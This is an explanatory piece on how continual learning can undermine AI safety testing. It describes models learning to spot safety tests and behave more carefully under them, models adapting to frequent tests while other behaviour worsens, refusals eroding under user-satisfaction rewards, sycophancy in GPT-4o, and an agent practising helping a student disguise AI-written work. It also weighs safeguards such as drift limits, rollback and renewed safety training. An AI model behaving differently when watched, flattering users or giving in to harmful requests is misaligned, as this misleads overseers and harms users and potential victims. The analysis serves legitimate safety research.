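A test from January still describes a frozen model in June. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that test results gradually become outdated once a model learns from its users. It gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then changes over the next six months.

The assistant may learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, which would make earlier tests of its abilities outdated. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests and behave more carefully when it sees them.

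The last change is the most closely tied to learning from corrections. Users sometimes object when the assistant refuses, and many of them are professionals with a legitimate task or annoyed programmers. If the assistant is trained on user satisfaction, it learns that giving in after an objection usually pleases people, so its refusals weaken even when nobody is attacking it. The feedback can't correct this, because a criminal who gets the answer is as satisfied as a security researcher, and the eventual victim isn't in the conversation.

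A test that compares each checkpoint only with the one before can miss such a change. Suppose a model refuses 99% of a certain kind of dangerous request, odds of 99 to 1, and each update lowers the natural logarithm of those odds by 0.1. In a test with 500 requests, the first update would raise the expected number of failures from 5 to about 5.5, too small a difference to notice. After 20 updates there would be about 35 failures, compared with 32 for the previous checkpoint and 5 for the original. After 46 updates the model would refuse only half of the requests. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, this would take less than ten days.

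*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses changes in a model's goals as well as its refusals. Before release, developers choose the training data and can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. During deployment, the model trains on whatever work people give it, so the post describes this as another phase of training with a different aim, doing the job well. It compares this to billing by the hour, which can make people less honest about their time. In one of its examples, from OpenClaw-RL, a simulated student wanted help with homework that didn't look AI-written. The agent learned a style, but it also practised helping someone hide where the work came from.

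The paper predicts two further mechanisms. First, an agent might notice that its goals conflict, for instance when honesty makes it less helpful, and resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. A learning agent can keep that conclusion after the chat ends, unlike a frozen chatbot. Second, if many copies share weights or memories, one copy's conclusion can spread to the rest. The paper acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals at all.

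The argument about training data has the most support, since user rewards led to behaviour that developers didn't want both in ChatGPT, which flattered users, and in Williams and colleagues' work with simulated users. The other two mechanisms remain mostly speculative, at least for changes to weights. The writers worry more about all three when updates are unbounded, so that the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version developers tested, and when nobody can read what it has learned. Notes are easier to read, but they can also make earlier test results out of date. An agent with frozen weights may behave differently after months of accumulating notes than it did on its first day, and a tester can't easily invent a realistic history of that length.

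In the February 2026 slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan points out that frequent testing can become misleading if the results influence training, because the model may adapt to the tests and keep passing them while its other behaviour gets worse. Chan is less worried about forgetting, because large models, LoRA and replay have made it less severe. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found no such benefit from size in their supervised experiments, where models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost old abilities as they learned chemistry.

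### Keeping an updated model close to the one that passed

Developers have already used some of the possible safeguards, but mostly for other purposes or on a slower schedule.

| Safeguard | Where developers or researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| Tests before each release | At Cursor, for every Composer checkpoint |
| Limits on drift | As KL penalties in experiments; automatic retesting after too much drift is a proposal |
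| Logs of what the model learned | A proposal |
| Separate adapters | In experiments with fine-tuning datasets |
| Rollback | At OpenAI, after periodic releases |
| Renewed safety training | In experiments with fine-tuning datasets; a daily version is a proposal |

Cursor tests its model several times a day, but the only test it has named measures coding. A full safety evaluation takes longer, and Chan considers current methods too expensive to run continually. Chan mentions a cheaper option, which is to check that behaviour stays the same when it should. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws at night as it does by day, and a tester can check this even after the laws have changed. The LessWrong writers find it plausible, but not certain, that companies will keep a constantly learning model mostly in-house and release snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly.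 Testers would then have a fixed model to evaluate, but a correction such as `read_table` would again have to wait for the next release.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests testing the mechanism behind a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update. Recent results suggest this would be difficult. *SafeEvo* (2026) followed the circuits behind refusal in Llama 3 8B through safety training and found that they gradually changed, and that several different circuits could produce refusals. In Ruellan's experiments, Llama's refusals after renewed training largely survived the removal of the internal direction that seemed to control them. Checking the mechanism may therefore raise false alarms, and finding it intact does not guarantee that the model will still refuse.

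A limit on drift has to be measured from the version that passed the full evaluation. In the example with 46 updates, the KL divergence on dangerous requests never exceeds about 0.0013 in a single step, but the total distance from the original reaches 1.6. The choice of requests to measure also matters, because if one request in 10,000 is dangerous, even the total adds only 0.00016 to the average over all traffic, and a limit on that average would never be triggered.

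Luo and colleagues proved a guarantee for the case in which the developer does measure on the right prompts. If $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of a response in tokens and $\bar D$ the average KL(old, new) per token on responses by the old model, then

$$|\text{change in average reward}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 500 tokens, an average divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the score changes by at most 0.5. To guarantee a change of at most 0.05, the divergence would have to stay below 0.00001, which leaves little room for learning. The true change is usually far smaller than the bound, so a drift limit is more useful as a trigger for new tests than as proof of safety.

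If a developer detects a problem such as weakened refusals, a log of which conversations went into each update would let them look for the cause and retrain without the conversations responsible. But logging doesn't prevent such problems by itself, and the log contains users' conversations, which the company may have promised to delete.

The Oxford proposal to separate stable safety components from ones that keep learning would need more than adapters trained on top of frozen weights, because an adapter changes the output of the whole model. When Alssum and colleagues trained only adapters, the model still answered two thirds of the harmful requests. Bach and colleagues also tested O-LoRA, which keeps each new task's adapter at right angles to the earlier ones. It lowered the attack success rate to 16.5% on Qwen2.5, from 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model's accuracy on earlier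 tasks fell by 8.8 points instead of 1.7.

Rolling back shared weights discards every useful correction made since the restored checkpoint, unless the developer has a log that lets it train on them again. Developers also roll back only after someone notices a problem. OpenAI took two days to conclude that its flattering version of GPT-4o was unacceptable, even though that failure was visible in ordinary chats. If an update weakened refusals of rare requests, the problem would be harder to spot.

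Renewed safety training has the best experimental support, because the replay methods kept attack rates low even when some of the new data was harmful. The LessWrong writers suggest training the model briefly on its intended character every day before the new version goes out. They also think fast updates would help, since a developer who discovers a failure in use could train it away within hours. The main known drawback is needless refusals. Users would complain about those, and training on their complaints would push the model to refuse less, so it could counteract the safety training at every update. None of the experiments ran long enough to show which would have the stronger effect. The longest sequence had six datasets, while a model that changes every five hours goes through about 1,750 updates a year.
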